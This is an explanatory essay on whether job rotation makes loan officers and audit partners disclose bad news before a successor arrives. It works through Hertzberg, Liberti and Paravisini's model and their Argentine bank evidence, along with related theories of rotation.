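# Anticipated discovery by a successor: does rotation work because the next person will check the files?

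## How rotation could change behaviour before and after a handover

Rotation is a rule that moves a task or a client from one person to another after a set time. Banks apply it to loan officers, the American foreign service applies it to diplomats, and several countries require it of the partners who lead company audits. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, trace the idea that rotation keeps people honest to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that it makes officials easier to monitor, and to the economist Bengt Holmström, who suggested in 1982 that it gives an employer "independent readings" of the conditions in which people work. When they wrote, they knew of no empirical evidence that rotation improved incentives.

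A bank might put one officer in charge of its loan to a small furniture maker. She recommends how much to lend, visits the workshop, and gives the firm a risk grade every month. The bank requires officers to give up a client after about three years. In the thirtieth month, she learns that the firm's largest customer has stopped paying its bills. She can lower the grade, or leave it unchanged and hope the problem passes before a colleague takes over the file in six months. The officer handing over the file is the incumbent, and the colleague receiving it is the successor. This is a scheduled handover because the incumbent knows roughly when it will happen. An unexpected transfer would give her no time to change her conduct beforehand.

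What the successor can do with the file depends on whether the information in it is hard or soft. The unpaid invoices are hard information. The incumbent can leave them out of her report, but anyone who finds them later can show them to a superior as proof. Her sense that the owner has lost heart is soft information, a judgement that nobody else can verify. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) makes the same distinction. Its example of soft information is an officer's view of whether a borrower is honest and has people to fall back on in a bad year. If the officer never tried to find out, a later reader of the file can hardly tell.

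### Why people hide bad news about their own work

The officer has two duties that conflict. She recommended the loan and managed the client, but she also reports on how the loan is doing, so a low grade reflects on her earlier judgement. On the other hand, reporting trouble early shows that she is good at spotting it. Which matters more depends on what her superiors would conclude about her. Economists call such incentives career concerns, which come from what superiors infer about a person's ability rather than from a contract. If the bank infers more about her from a failing loan than from a prompt warning, she does better to say nothing.

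Staying silent also leaves time for the furniture maker to find a new customer and recover, in which case nobody will ever learn that the grade was wrong in month thirty. That possibility is a stronger reason to stay silent when the handover is two years away than when it is two months away.

The problem also occurs outside banks. Hertzberg and colleagues cite research on pension fund managers who sell their losing shares before the annual evaluation, reports of police who record offences under less serious categories, and a study of teachers who cheated on their pupils' standardised tests. The researchers detected the teachers' cheating by following classes from one teacher to the next, much as a bank can compare an incumbent with a successor.

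A successor has little reason to help conceal the loan's problems. She now reports on the loan but did not make it, so for a short while after the handover its problems do not count against her, and finding them counts in her favour. She also has a reason to report them quickly, because if she withholds them for a year, she will be held responsible for them.

### Four effects and when each should appear

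If the incumbent expects her successor to find the unpaid invoices, she gains little by hiding them for another six months. She may prefer to lower the grade now and at least get credit for having noticed. Anticipated discovery is the incumbent's expectation that the successor will find and report what she left out. The auditing literature calls a similar idea a peer review effect, which *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang) lists among the benefits that supporters of rotation claim.

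Anticipated discovery should lead people to disclose true bad news before the handover. The effect should be weak when the information is hard to verify, because a successor who cannot prove her suspicions poses little threat. The successor should also find few surprises after taking over. If the mechanism worked perfectly, she would find nothing new, and a manager who judged the rotation rule by what successors found would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

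A fresh look can work even if the incumbent behaves no differently. The successor opens the file and notices problems that the incumbent hid or failed to see. More bad news should therefore come out after the handover, even if the handover was a surprise. In *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) identified changes of partner from the names copied on public letters between companies and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. They found no evidence that misstatements in the accounts became rarer or more common after a change of partner. However, companies discovered and announced more restatements, which are corrections to accounts already published. Companies also set aside more against tax benefits that they might never be able to use. This suggests that departing partners had not cleared up every doubtful item before they left.

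Rotation also ends a close relationship with the client. Over three years an officer and a borrower may become friends or begin to trade favours, which last only while both expect to go on dealing with each other. Treatment of the client should therefore become stricter once the successor arrives. Some of the change could come sooner, because an incumbent with six months left has few favours still to collect and may stop covering for the client without thinking about the successor. However, opponents of rotation in auditing object that the departing partner takes knowledge of the client with her, so mistakes could rise after a handover even as favouritism falls.

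Rotation does not always end the relationship, because some countries let partners return to a former client after a compulsory cooling-off period. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that partners were more likely to return where the client had faced larger audit adjustments (corrections to its draft accounts that the auditor requires before publication) just before the cooling-off period ended. Those who returned then tended to issue more favourable opinions on their old clients' accounts. A partner who expects to return still has a reason to protect the relationship, so rotation would do less to loosen it.

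Shirking before handover works against the benefits of rotation. The incumbent puts less effort into work whose results will appear only after they have left. Suppose a loan officer grants a twelve-month loan in month thirty of a thirty-six-month posting. The loan falls due in month forty-two, when the successor is in charge. If the borrower fails to pay and the information is soft, the bank cannot tell whether the first officer chose badly or the second neglected to chase the money. Bhowal and colleagues argue that both officers will therefore make less effort, the incumbent in choosing borrowers and the successor in monitoring them.

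On this account, discipline and shirking are always both present, and which is stronger depends on how much hard information is available. The same officer could show both in one month. She might admit the problems with the furniture maker, whose unpaid invoices are in the file, and grant a new loan to someone else after a five-minute conversation.

| Effect | When it should appear | Expected change | A further sign |
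|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated discovery | Before the handover | The incumbent reports more of the bad news that is true | The successor finds little; the effect is weak where information is soft |
| Fresh look | After the handover | The successor reports problems that the incumbent missed | It appears after surprise transfers too |
| End of a close relationship | Mainly after, perhaps shortly before | The client gets less favourable treatment | It weakens if the incumbent expects to return |
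| Shirking before handover | Effort falls before; losses appear after | The incumbent takes less care over work that will outlast her posting | Work that ends before the handover does not suffer |

### Why timing alone does not settle the matter

Even when a successor finds errors, the discovery doesn't show whether the predecessor behaved differently in expectation of being replaced. People nevertheless often cite what comes out after a change of personnel as proof that rotation works. According to *Data Points*, published by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees American auditors, an average of 29% of companies that announced a serious restatement between 2005 and 2024 had changed auditor in the preceding year, compared with an average of 11% among companies in general. The new auditors may well have found their predecessors' errors, but a company whose accounts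 are in disorder may also be more likely to lose its auditor in the first place. The figures also include changes of auditor for any reason, not only those required by a rotation rule.

An improvement before the handover is better evidence that the incumbent fears discovery, but it also has other possible causes. She may know the client better in her third year than in her first. She may have stopped protecting a friend. She may feel safe speaking because she believes, rightly or wrongly, that nothing she reveals at the end of a posting can hurt her. Or she may foresee that a cautious successor will cut the firm's credit and push it into default, so her low grade accurately predicts a default that the handover itself will cause.

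Some of these explanations can be distinguished by how reports change over time. Learning should improve reports gradually, and the improvement should last. Fear of a successor should improve them as the handover date approaches, but the improvement should fade if the date passes and the incumbent keeps the file. Distinguishing fear of exposure from a cooling friendship would require evidence beyond dates, because either could produce a fading improvement.

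### What a convincing test needs

The date of the handover must be unrelated to the state of the file. At the Argentine bank that Hertzberg and colleagues studied, a borrower more than thirty days behind with its interest often went to a specialist in bad debts, so comparing files that changed hands with files that did not would mostly have meant comparing bad loans with good ones. A three-year rule avoids this problem because the date depends on when the officer took on the client. Since clients arrive at different times, one officer will have some files close to their handover date and others far from it, which allows a comparison within that officer's own work.

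The effect of expecting a successor is easier to isolate if the bank does not apply the rotation rule too strictly. Some officers who expected to leave will then stay, and any change in their conduct must come from the expectation, because no successor handled the file. Bhowal and colleagues used this kind of variation at an Indian bank, where scheduled moves came anywhere between the thirty-third and thirty-ninth month. They looked separately at loans that an officer had expected to leave to a successor but saw through to the end.

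A test also needs a measure of each firm's actual condition. If the furniture maker's grade falls in month thirty-three, its officer may have become more candid, or the firm may be selling less furniture. The grades other banks gave the firm that month help distinguish these explanations, as does a record of whether it later defaulted. The test should also check whether low grades predict default, because an incumbent who nervously marked down every client would report much more bad news without giving the bank a better idea of which loans would fail.

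Finally, exposure has to harm the incumbent more than confession. If the bank punished both alike, she would do better to keep quiet and hope that the successor missed the invoices. A small difference may not be enough. If successors find half of what incumbents hide, and an incumbent who escapes detection faces no penalty, the penalty for exposure must be more than twice the penalty for confession to give her a reason to confess. It must be larger still if the firm might recover in the meantime. The published version of the Argentine study, by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), bases its explanation on this difference in penalties. Career records can also help to rule out the story about friendship. An officer's career should suffer when she reports bad news in the middle of a relationship if officers keep quiet to protect their reputations as lenders, but not if they do so mainly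 as a favour to clients, because her report would then be a sign of integrity.

The available kinds of evidence meet these conditions unevenly. Theory can show when an incumbent would choose to confess, but not how often real offices satisfy its assumptions. Personnel records come closest to a full test, because an employer can match an officer's reports with the date of her move and her later career. However, records from a single bank with a single rule cannot show how its officers would have behaved under a different one. Audit records cover many clients and, where the law compels rotation, include rotation dates that did not depend on the client's condition. They are weaker evidence of whether the accounts were true, since an audit adjustment shows an error that somebody caught but not how many remain. Outsiders also seldom learn how exposure affected a partner's standing in her firm.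 In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the truth and can decide at random who should expect a reviewer, but participants receive only a small payment and have no career at stake.

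## Models of why an incumbent would report before a successor arrives

Hertzberg and colleagues built a small mathematical model, with one borrower, two loan officers and three periods, to show when an incumbent would rather confess than be found out. The first officer sets the terms of the loan and manages it for two periods. She keeps the loan in the third period unless the bank has committed to rotation, in which case she hands it to the second officer.

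Each officer is either skilled or unskilled, with equal probability. Nobody knows which, including the officer herself, and she cares only about how likely the bank thinks she is to be skilled. The bank does not pay her for her reports. A bonus for every loan she marked down would give her a perverse incentive when recommending loans.

A skilled officer's loan starts out sound with probability *p*, and an unskilled officer's with probability 1 − *p*. If the loan is bad, a skilled officer notices with probability *q*, and an unskilled one with probability 1 − *q*. Both *p* and *q* are above one half. The borrower's prospects can change only once, between the first and second periods. They reverse with probability *d*, which is below one half, so a sound loan can go bad through bad luck and a bad one can recover.

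In this model, an officer who notices trouble decides whether to report it. Bad news is hard information, meaning she can prove it but cannot make it up. A report of trouble is therefore always true, but an officer who reports no trouble may have found none or may be hiding it.

### Why the incumbent hides bad news and the successor does not

When the incumbent reports a bad loan, the bank has to weigh her mistake in making it against her skill in noticing it. If she reports in the first period, the bank's belief that she is skilled becomes

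(1 − *p*)*q* / [(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)].

When *p* equals *q*, the good and bad impressions cancel and the belief stays at one half. When *p* is greater than *q*, the belief falls below one half, because the state of the loan reveals more about her than her alertness does. Hertzberg and colleagues prove that she then always hides bad news in the first period. They compare her to the banks in Raghuram Rajan's 1994 paper, which renew bad loans to keep up a reputation for good lending.

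The successor did not make the loan, so if she reports it, the bank's belief in her skill rises from one half to *q*. She therefore reports everything she can find. Since she is as likely to be skilled as not, she finds a bad loan half the time.

If the incumbent stays silent and the successor exposes the loan, the bank concludes that the incumbent both made a bad loan and failed to notice.

### A worked example

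A simplified, one-period version covers only the incumbent's last chance to report before the handover. It uses *p* = 0.8, *d* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.65, which are invented for illustration and do not come from Hertzberg and colleagues. It also assumes that the bank expects an incumbent who finds bad news to report it.

A loan that is bad just before the handover was either bad from the start and stayed bad, or sound at first and went bad. The probability of a bad loan is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for a skilled officer and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for an unskilled one. Multiplying each probability by the chance that the officer notices gives the figures below. Because the two types are equally common, the bank's belief that the officer is skilled is the skilled officer's figure divided by the sum of both figures.

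| What the bank sees | Chance if the incumbent is skilled | Chance if she is unskilled | Belief that she is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incumbent reports the bad loan | 0.32 × 0.65 = 0.208 | 0.68 × 0.35 = 0.238 | 0.208 / 0.446 = 0.47 |
| The incumbent is silent, and there is no successor | 1 − 0.208 = 0.792 | 1 − 0.238 = 0.762 | 0.792 / 1.554 = 0.51 |
| The incumbent is silent, and the successor exposes the loan | 0.32 × 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.056 | 0.68 × 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.221 | 0.056 / 0.277 = 0.20 |
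| Neither of them reports anything | 0.792 − 0.056 = 0.736 | 0.762 − 0.221 = 0.541 | 0.736 / 1.277 = 0.58 |

Without a successor, an incumbent who knows that the loan is bad gets 0.47 from confessing and 0.51 from staying silent, so she stays silent. With a successor who finds the problem half the time, silence gives her either 0.20 or 0.58 with equal probability, an average of 0.39, so she does better to confess.

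Reporting becomes the better choice once the chance of discovery rises above about 0.2, so the successor does not have to be very thorough. If the chance is 0.1, silence is worth 0.49 on average, which is still more than reporting. At 0.2 silence is worth 0.47, about the same as reporting, and at 0.3 it is worth 0.44.

This result holds because the bank's belief that the incumbent is skilled is higher after she confesses (0.47) than after her successor exposes her (0.20). The two figures differ only because skilled officers are more likely to notice a bad loan. If *q* were 0.5, skilled and unskilled officers would notice equally often. The bank's belief would then fall to 0.32 either way, and the incumbent would have no reason to confess first.

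### The range in which rotation matters

Even without rotation, some incumbents would confess in the second period. By then the loan may have gone bad through no fault of theirs, so admitting it does less damage. Hertzberg and colleagues show that an incumbent who will never be replaced reports in the second period if *q* is above *p* − *d*(2*p* − 1), which is 0.68 in the example.

Rotation lowers the threshold for reporting, but the model then has two thresholds because the outcome depends partly on what the bank expects. In the example, the only stable outcome above about 0.63 is for the incumbent to report bad news, and below about 0.60 it is for her to hide it. In between, either outcome can persist. If the bank expects every incumbent to hide bad news, exposure shows that she made a bad loan but does not suggest that she failed to notice it, so the bank's belief falls to 0.32 instead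 of 0.20. Because exposure damages her reputation less, concealment is easier to sustain.

In the example, rotation is certain to change the incumbent's behaviour only if *q* is between about 0.63 and 0.68. Above that range she would have confessed before the end anyway, and below it she may hide the problem despite the successor. Anticipated discovery can therefore work, but the model gives no reason to expect it to work in every office that rotates its staff.

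### Why incumbents wait until the handover is near

An incumbent who expects to have to confess eventually may still do better by waiting. In the example, a report in the first period would reduce the bank's belief to 0.13 / 0.41, or 0.32. If she waits, there is a 0.2 chance that the loan recovers, in which case the successor will find nothing and the belief will be 0.58. If the loan does not recover, she can still confess just before the handover and end up at 0.47. Waiting therefore leaves the belief at an average of 0.2 × 0.58 + 0.8 × 0.47, or about 0.49.

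Rotation therefore leads the incumbent to disclose bad news only just before the successor can report it. The furniture maker's loan officer would keep quiet in month twelve and speak up in month thirty-five. After the handover, the successor reports freely for a while, but as she makes her own decisions about the loan, she too becomes responsible for it and has a reason to hide bad news. Hertzberg and colleagues looked for this cycle in the Argentine bank's records.

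Taken literally, the model implies that a bank should rotate its officers as often as possible. The paper does not recommend this, because the model leaves out the drawbacks of rotation. The bank loses knowledge at each handover, and an officer who expects to leave soon has less reason to learn about the borrower.

### When the successor cannot prove what she finds

The incumbent's choice depends on the chance that the successor will both find the problem and be able to prove it. Suppose the successor notices half of all bad loans but can prove only a third of those cases. The chance of doing both is then one in six (about 0.17), which is below the 0.2 at which confessing becomes the better choice, so the incumbent goes back to hiding bad news.

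Requiring proof also protects the bank from a successor who invents problems. In the example, reporting trouble raises the bank's belief in her skill to 0.65, while saying nothing lowers it slightly, to 0.47, since she may have missed something. She could therefore gain from false reports if the bank took her word. A bank that understood this would discount what she said, and the incumbent would have little to fear from her. Hertzberg and colleagues say this is why their theory needs bad news to be verifiable.

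A successor must also be willing to look for problems. In the model she notices them without effort, but a real successor has to read the file and visit the workshop. Bhowal and colleagues argue that successors are likely to make this effort when management can use hard information to check whether they did. Hard information therefore makes discovery more likely as well as easier to prove.

Without the incumbent's report, the bank may see only that a loan failed after two officers had handled it. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyses this sort of problem. Border's lecture notes on the paper, also titled *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), describe the task as finding a way to pay team members who can observe the team's total output but not each other's effort.

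Suppose that one more day spent checking a borrower would save the bank $1,000, and that the incumbent would need at least $600 to do the extra work. She would do it if she received the whole benefit, but not if she split it equally with her successor and got $500. The successor would reason in the same way about a day spent chasing late payments. Holmström proved that, in general, no rule that always divides exactly what a team produces among its members can remove this problem. An employer outside the team can do better by withholding money from everyone when the result is poor. A bank could likewise hold both officers fully responsible for a failed loan, but each would then suffer for the other's mistakes and for bad luck.

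Rasmusen (1987) replied that Holmström's result does not generally hold when people dislike risk. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member of the team but one when the result is poor. If a loan passed between two officers, the bank would punish one of them, and the threat would deter both only if neither knew in advance who would be spared. Such a contract might make both officers work harder, but it would give the incumbent no particular reason to tell the bank what she knew. If silence might postpone the failure, she would have a reason to keep quiet.

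Holmström's paper thus contains an argument for rotation and an argument against it. He concluded that comparing workers is useful only for the information it provides, and that competition has no value of its own. If a successor can verify what she finds, the bank gets a second assessment of the same loan and can judge the incumbent against it. Otherwise, the bank can't tell which of the two caused a bad result. The second assessment also has to be independent, because the bank learns nothing new if the successor copies the furniture maker's old grade into the next monthly report.

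### When the successor would rather keep quiet

The model leaves out some reasons a successor may stay silent. She may like her predecessor, owe her a favour, or be open to a deal. Economists call it collusion when staff agree to keep something from their employer, and the usual starting point is Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, which Bhowal and colleagues cite. Rotation helps against collusion between an officer and a borrower because it removes the officer, but it does not prevent a deal between an incumbent and her successor.

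In the example, such a deal would leave both better off, provided that the bank suspects nothing. Suppose the successor has found the bad loan. The bank's belief in the incumbent's skill is 0.20 if she reports it and 0.58 if she does not, so the incumbent gains 0.38 from her silence. The successor loses 0.18, the difference between 0.65 and 0.47. Because the incumbent gains more than she loses, a large enough favour could compensate her. But the incumbent would have to trust her, since she could accept the favour and report the loan anyway.

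The successor will also be an incumbent one day. Officers might therefore settle into a custom of never exposing their predecessors, expecting their own successors to do the same for them. If everyone followed it, the bank would learn nothing and its belief about each officer would stay at 0.50. But the custom would be fragile in the example, because a successor would gain more by breaking it than she would risk losing later. Breaking it would raise her standing from 0.50 to 0.65. If her own successor then refused to protect her, she could still confess to any bad loan before leaving, and her standing would be 0.47 instead of 0.50.

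Colleagues can, however, punish someone who breaks ranks in other ways, such as refusing to help her or passing her their worst clients. All the officers in the Argentine division worked in one building, which would have made such punishment easier, but would also have made it easier for a successor to ask what had happened with a file.

The prospect of another successor can also encourage honesty, because an officer who protects her predecessor eventually takes on the blame for the loan herself. Following a custom of silence is therefore risky for anyone who inherits a loan that will fail soon, and much less risky where problems take many years to appear.

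### Speaking freely because one is leaving

Another group of theories predicts more honesty before a transfer, but for the opposite reason. They start from the ratchet effect, in which good results lead an employer to set higher targets. An officer who discovers that her clients could profitably borrow twice as much may keep this to herself, because reporting it would raise next year's target. Ickes and Samuelson (1987), in *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations*, used this idea to explain why Soviet enterprises and the American military routinely moved people between jobs, even though each move wasted experience. If someone else must meet next year's target, the current holder has no reason to hide how productive the job can be.

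In the model in *Using Job Rotation to Extract Employee Information* (Arya and Mittendorf, 2004), an employee who is about to move can describe the job candidly because the employer will use the description mainly to judge the next person. *Private Information and Intertemporal Job Assignments* (Prescott and Townsend, 2005) reaches a similar result in a more general model, where a person moving to another project reports truthfully as long as their pay does not depend on the report.

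In these models the incumbent reports because nothing she reveals can hurt her, whereas with anticipated discovery she reports because she might be hurt if her successor finds what she left out. Hertzberg and colleagues point out that the ratchet argument requires an employee's career not to depend on how well she seems to have done in earlier postings. Their own explanation requires that it does. An officer worried that her targets will be raised hides how easy her job is, while one worried about her reputation hides how badly it has gone.

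The two accounts also differ on how much a bank should want the successor to know. Arya and Mittendorf see an advantage in a newcomer knowing less about the job, because she is easier to motivate. An example from Prescott and Townsend shows why. Full effort succeeds 60% of the time on either of two types of project. Each type also has a shortcut that succeeds 20% of the time on that type and never on the other. Someone who knows the project can pick the right shortcut, but a newcomer has to guess, so her chance of success with a shortcut is only 10%. She is less tempted to take one, so the employer can get full effort from her with a smaller reward for success. Anticipated discovery, however, needs a successor who knows as much as possible. A bank that kept her ignorant to make her work harder would also make her less likely to find the unpaid invoices.

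Both theories predict candour near the end of a posting, so the timing of reports cannot distinguish them. A better test would be an incumbent who is about to leave a file that nobody will examine again. She should still be candid if incumbents speak because they are safe, but should stay silent if they speak because they fear discovery.

Rotation might be useful without changing anyone's conduct. Ortega's *Job rotation as a learning mechanism* (2001) argues that employers who rotate people through jobs learn more about both, especially when they knew little about either to begin with. Ortega thought this explanation fitted the existing evidence better than explanations based on motivation. The popularity of rotation therefore doesn't prove that it makes people more honest, because employers could have adopted it to find out who is good at what.

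### What happens if rotation wipes the record

*On the incentive effects of job rotation* (Hakenes and Katolnik, 2017) is about effort rather than reporting. A new employee works hard to impress her employer. As the employer learns how able she is, each further result matters less to her reputation, and she slackens. Moving her to a job where her ability is uncertain again gives her a new reason to work hard. But a short posting leaves less time for her to benefit from early effort.

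An earlier version of the model by Katolnik (2014), in *Essays on Organizational Design and Teams*, shows how quickly effort falls. The employee's effort at time *t* in a posting of length *T* is

log[(α²*T* + σ²) / (α²*t* + σ²)] / *c*,

where the logarithm is natural, α² measures how uncertain the employer is about her ability at the start, σ² measures how much luck affects her results, and *c* is how costly she finds effort. If all three equal 1, the most efficient level of effort is also 1. In a posting of three periods, she begins at 1.39, which is more than she should do. Her effort falls to 0.69 after one period, 0.29 after two, and zero at the handover. In a posting of six periods, it would still be 0.56 after three.

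This is shirking before handover, which Hertzberg and colleagues' model cannot capture because its officers detect problems without effort. The two results could easily apply to the same person. An incumbent might fear her successor enough to disclose everything she knows, but know very little because she stopped visiting the furniture maker months before.

The best length of posting in Katolnik's model is about 3.9 times σ²/α², where σ² measures the role of luck in results and α² measures uncertainty about a new person's ability. Employers should therefore rotate people less often when luck plays a large part, and more often when they know little about a new person's ability. Very short postings do badly in this model because the employee never has much to gain from working. Hertzberg and colleagues' simple model leaves out effort and sets no lower limit on the length of a posting.

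The deeper disagreement is about what happens to an employee's record after a transfer. Katolnik assumes that the transfer erases it, so the employee's next department learns nothing about how she performed. An incumbent would then have no reason to fear exposure, because her successor's findings could no longer affect her reputation. Anticipated discovery works only if the bank keeps a dated record of who handled the loan and what they reported, and passes later discoveries on to the incumbent's next department. A bank that does this gives up the fresh start that makes people work harder in Katolnik's model.

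## Loan officers at an Argentine bank with a three-year rule

Hertzberg and colleagues studied a large multinational bank that kept such a record. The study covers its Argentine division for businesses with sales below $50 million. The files list, month by month, which officer was in charge of each firm, how she rated it and how much it owed. They run from December 1997 to December 2004 and cover 1,248 firms, 100 officers and 4,191 officer-firm pairings. The detailed figures come from the April 2008 draft, and some may have changed before the article appeared in 2010.

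The median firm owed the bank about $200,000 and borrowed from seven lenders in all. Each month, its loan officer rated its risk from 1 (safest) to 5. She could choose freely among 1, 2 and 3, but had to give a 4 or 5 to a firm already in default. The ratings were informative on average. Over the main period of the study, 10% of firms rated 1 defaulted within twelve months, compared with 37% of those rated 2 and 49% of those rated 3. An officer might still wait before reporting trouble, because more than half of the firms rated 2 or 3 did not default within the next twelve months.

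Officers earned a fixed wage and a year-end bonus. The bank set the bonus at its discretion, but its internal policies implied that officers whose clients brought in more revenue would get more. Their contracts did not reward accurate ratings. A downgrade that led the bank to lend less could therefore reduce an officer's bonus as well as harm her reputation.

### How the rule made a test possible

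The bank's credit policies recommended that an officer keep a client for at most three years. Managers followed this loosely. The chance that a client would change officers in any given month stayed below 5% for the first two and a half years, rose above 15% as the third anniversary approached, and fell by half over the following six months. Of the relationships that reached month 34, 58% ended within three months. (A steady chance of 15% a month would have ended only 39% of them, so the true peak must have been nearer 25%.)

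An officer could therefore see a handover coming. To find out whether this affected how she rated firms, Hertzberg and colleagues had to separate changes in her behavior from changes in the firms. They used a public register at Argentina's central bank, to which every lender reported a monthly rating of each borrower on the same five-point scale. If her rating of a firm changed as her three years ran out, but other lenders' ratings of it did not, the cause was more likely to be the officer than the firm.

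They then estimated how well each month's rating predicted whether the firm would default in the following year. The estimate allowed for the average rating from the firm's other lenders, so a rating counted as useful only if it added to what those lenders already knew. It also allowed for differences between officers and for conditions in each industry in each month.

The central bank closed its register to the public from January 2002 to March 2003, so the main analysis stops in December 2001. The bank's own later records served mainly to show which firms went on to default.

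### Ratings got worse before they got better

About a year into a relationship, an officer's ratings helped predict which firms would default. A firm rated 2 was 20 percentage points more likely to default than a firm rated 1, even after allowing for the other banks' ratings. This gap had disappeared by the end of the second year, but by the end of the third it was 28 points.

| Months since the relationship began | Predictive power of the officer's ratings | Average rating, in standard deviations |
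|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 0.57 | −0.02 |
| 16–18 | 0.66 | −0.12 |
| 19–21 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| 22–24 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| 25–27 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| 28–30 | 0.89 | −0.06 |
| 31–33 | 0.79 | −0.02 |
| 34–36 (handover most likely) | 0.98 | −0.08 |
| 37–39 | 1.04 | −0.06 |
| 40–42 | 0.31 | −0.05 |

The middle column gives coefficients from the statistical model. The gap in default probability between firms rated 1 and firms rated 2 is about 5 percentage points when the coefficient is 0 and about 28 points when it is 1. In the last column, a negative figure means the firm's rating was more favourable than usual, given its ratings elsewhere. From month 37, the rows include both officers who kept their clients and successors who had just taken over.

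Both columns follow a similar cycle. In the second year the average rating became more optimistic, which means that officers were putting firms likely to default in the safest category. If they had only been making more mistakes, they would have marked some firms too low and others too high, and the average would not have moved. The optimism was greatest in months 19 to 21 and had almost gone by months 31 to 33.

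In the abstract of their published article, Hertzberg and colleagues report that an officer's reports become more accurate and contain more bad news when the officer anticipates rotation. Rotation limited how long officers hid problems, but it did not stop them from hiding them. Although these officers worked under the rule from the start, the monthly figures show that their ratings lost nearly all their value during the second year. If the furniture maker had begun to struggle in month 14, the bank might not have learned of it from its officer until about month 28.

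The recovery also came earlier than in the model, where incumbents wait until the last moment. Most of the improvement at the bank had happened by months 28 to 30, when the monthly chance of losing the client was still below 5%. This may be because officers knew only roughly when they would leave, so anyone who waited for the final month risked waiting too long.

Between months 19–21 and months 31–33, the average rating fell by only 0.12 of a standard deviation, equivalent to downgrading about one firm in eight by a single grade. This greatly improved prediction because the downgrades fell mainly on firms that later defaulted. Even so, the ratings never became very good predictors of default. Before statistical adjustment, the correlation between an officer's rating and default in the following year rose from about zero in months 25–27 to only 0.17 in months 34–36.

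In the year before the likely handover, the bank also lent significantly less to firms with worse ratings, which it had not done earlier in the relationship. Hertzberg and colleagues calculate that the average downgrade in that year reduced lending to the firm by 5% to 8.5%. Yet they estimate that total lending rose by 41% between months 19–21 and months 28–30, relative to what the same firms owed elsewhere. They argue that the bank lent more because it could now tell good borrowers from bad ones.

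The timing does not fit this argument well. The link between ratings and lending was strongest in months 22 to 24, when ratings were worst at predicting default. More than half of the growth in lending had taken place by then. The claim in the published abstract is narrower: rotation made the bank's lending decisions more sensitive to officers' reports.

### Whether the expected handover caused the improvement

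In 42% of the relationships that reached month 34, the officer still had the client after month 36, so no handover could have caused a default. These officers' ratings had also recovered before the deadline, which is evidence against the possibility that officers were correctly predicting defaults that the handover itself would cause. Hertzberg and colleagues found no significant difference before the deadline between officers who then left and those who stayed. Neither the firm's rating nor the officer's record of downgrades helped predict which relationships would end.

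This is the study's best evidence that expecting a handover was enough to change behaviour. However, the estimates for the two groups are imprecise, so the test could have missed a fairly large difference between them. The recovery looks somewhat weaker among the officers who stayed.

The ratings of officers who stayed past the deadline remained about as informative over the next six months as they had been at the deadline. The lack of further improvement counts against gradual learning, but the earlier improvement should have faded if the officers had feared only the successor. Some threat remained, since their monthly chance of losing the client was still higher than in the first two years. A clearer test would need to follow them for longer.

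The fall in predictive power in months 40 to 42 came from clients who had been reassigned to a new loan officer. The new officers' ratings predicted default very well in the first quarter after the handover, but in the second they were little better than the other banks' ratings. The model predicts such a decline, but this one was surprisingly fast and may partly reflect the small number of cases.

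Another test used a second rating over which the officer had no discretion. Each month she had to collect a firm's accounts, repayment history and collateral values for a computer formula that sorted firms into thirty risk categories. The formula's ability to predict default did not change systematically as the handover approached. Firms had therefore not become easier to assess in the third year, and officers had not stopped collecting the information the formula needed. They may still have put less effort into gathering soft information, such as an impression of the owner formed in a long conversation, because the formula did not use it.

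Anticipated discovery requires hard information that a successor can prove, but the bank already got a lot of such information from the formula behind its computer ratings. The officers were therefore probably hiding facts that a colleague could check but the formula did not cover. One example would be the furniture maker's loss of its largest customer, which could take months to show up in the accounts or in missed payments.

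Hertzberg and colleagues also checked whether a heavy workload explained the poor ratings. The cycle remained when they allowed for each officer having good and bad months. They found no similar cycle in other banks' ratings of the same firms, or in how often the firms defaulted. Relationships that last nearly three years might be unusual, so they repeated the analysis with all that had lasted at least 21 months. Ratings again got worse in the second year and better in the third.

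### What exposure did to officers' careers

These results show that officers changed their ratings before a handover, but not whether having a successor reveal a problem would have hurt them more than reporting it themselves. Hertzberg and colleagues had no salary records, so they used the number of firms an officer managed and the total those firms owed as signs of how highly the bank thought of her. They counted downgrades to a 2 or 3 in the six months on either side of the quarter when a handover was most likely, and compared the counts with the size of each officer's portfolio six months later.

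With the fullest set of controls, an officer who downgraded a firm in the six months before the likely handover later managed an estimated 14% fewer firms. If her successor downgraded it instead, she later managed about 28% fewer. For an officer with the median of ten clients, that means losing one or two clients in the first case and about three in the second.

The draft's introduction puts the penalty for exposure at two to four times the penalty for confession, but a later passage puts it at four to five times. The draft's estimates explain both ranges.

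| Measure of the officer's portfolio | Effect of reporting the problem herself | Effect of exposure by a successor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms, basic estimate | −0.104 | −0.466 | 4.5 |
| Number of firms, with further controls | −0.145 | −0.330 | 2.3 |
| Total lending, basic estimate | −0.170 | −0.701 | 4.1 |
| Total lending, with further controls | −0.184 | −0.681 | 3.7 |

The effects are changes in the logarithm of portfolio size, so −0.145 means a portfolio about 14% smaller. The further controls are the number of likely handovers that passed without a downgrade and the ratings that other banks gave the officer's clients. The higher range matches the basic estimates, and the lower range roughly matches the estimates with these controls. The estimates with controls are more reliable because an officer with many clients has more chances to be exposed. The published abstract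 gives no ratio, only the finding that bad news harms an officer's prospects less when she reports it herself.

New officers who downgraded a client in their first six months did not suffer a significant loss, in line with the theory. But the margin of error is wide enough to include a loss as large as the one incumbents suffered for reporting bad news themselves.

Officers' careers did not suffer when their successors raised a firm's rating, which suggests the bank was not simply punishing any disagreement between two officers. Officers who downgraded a client seven to twelve months before the likely handover went on to manage fewer firms, which does not fit the idea that officers were concealing problems as a favour to clients. Officers who reported bad news in their last six months also suffered for it, so they cannot have spoken up because they were safe from consequences.

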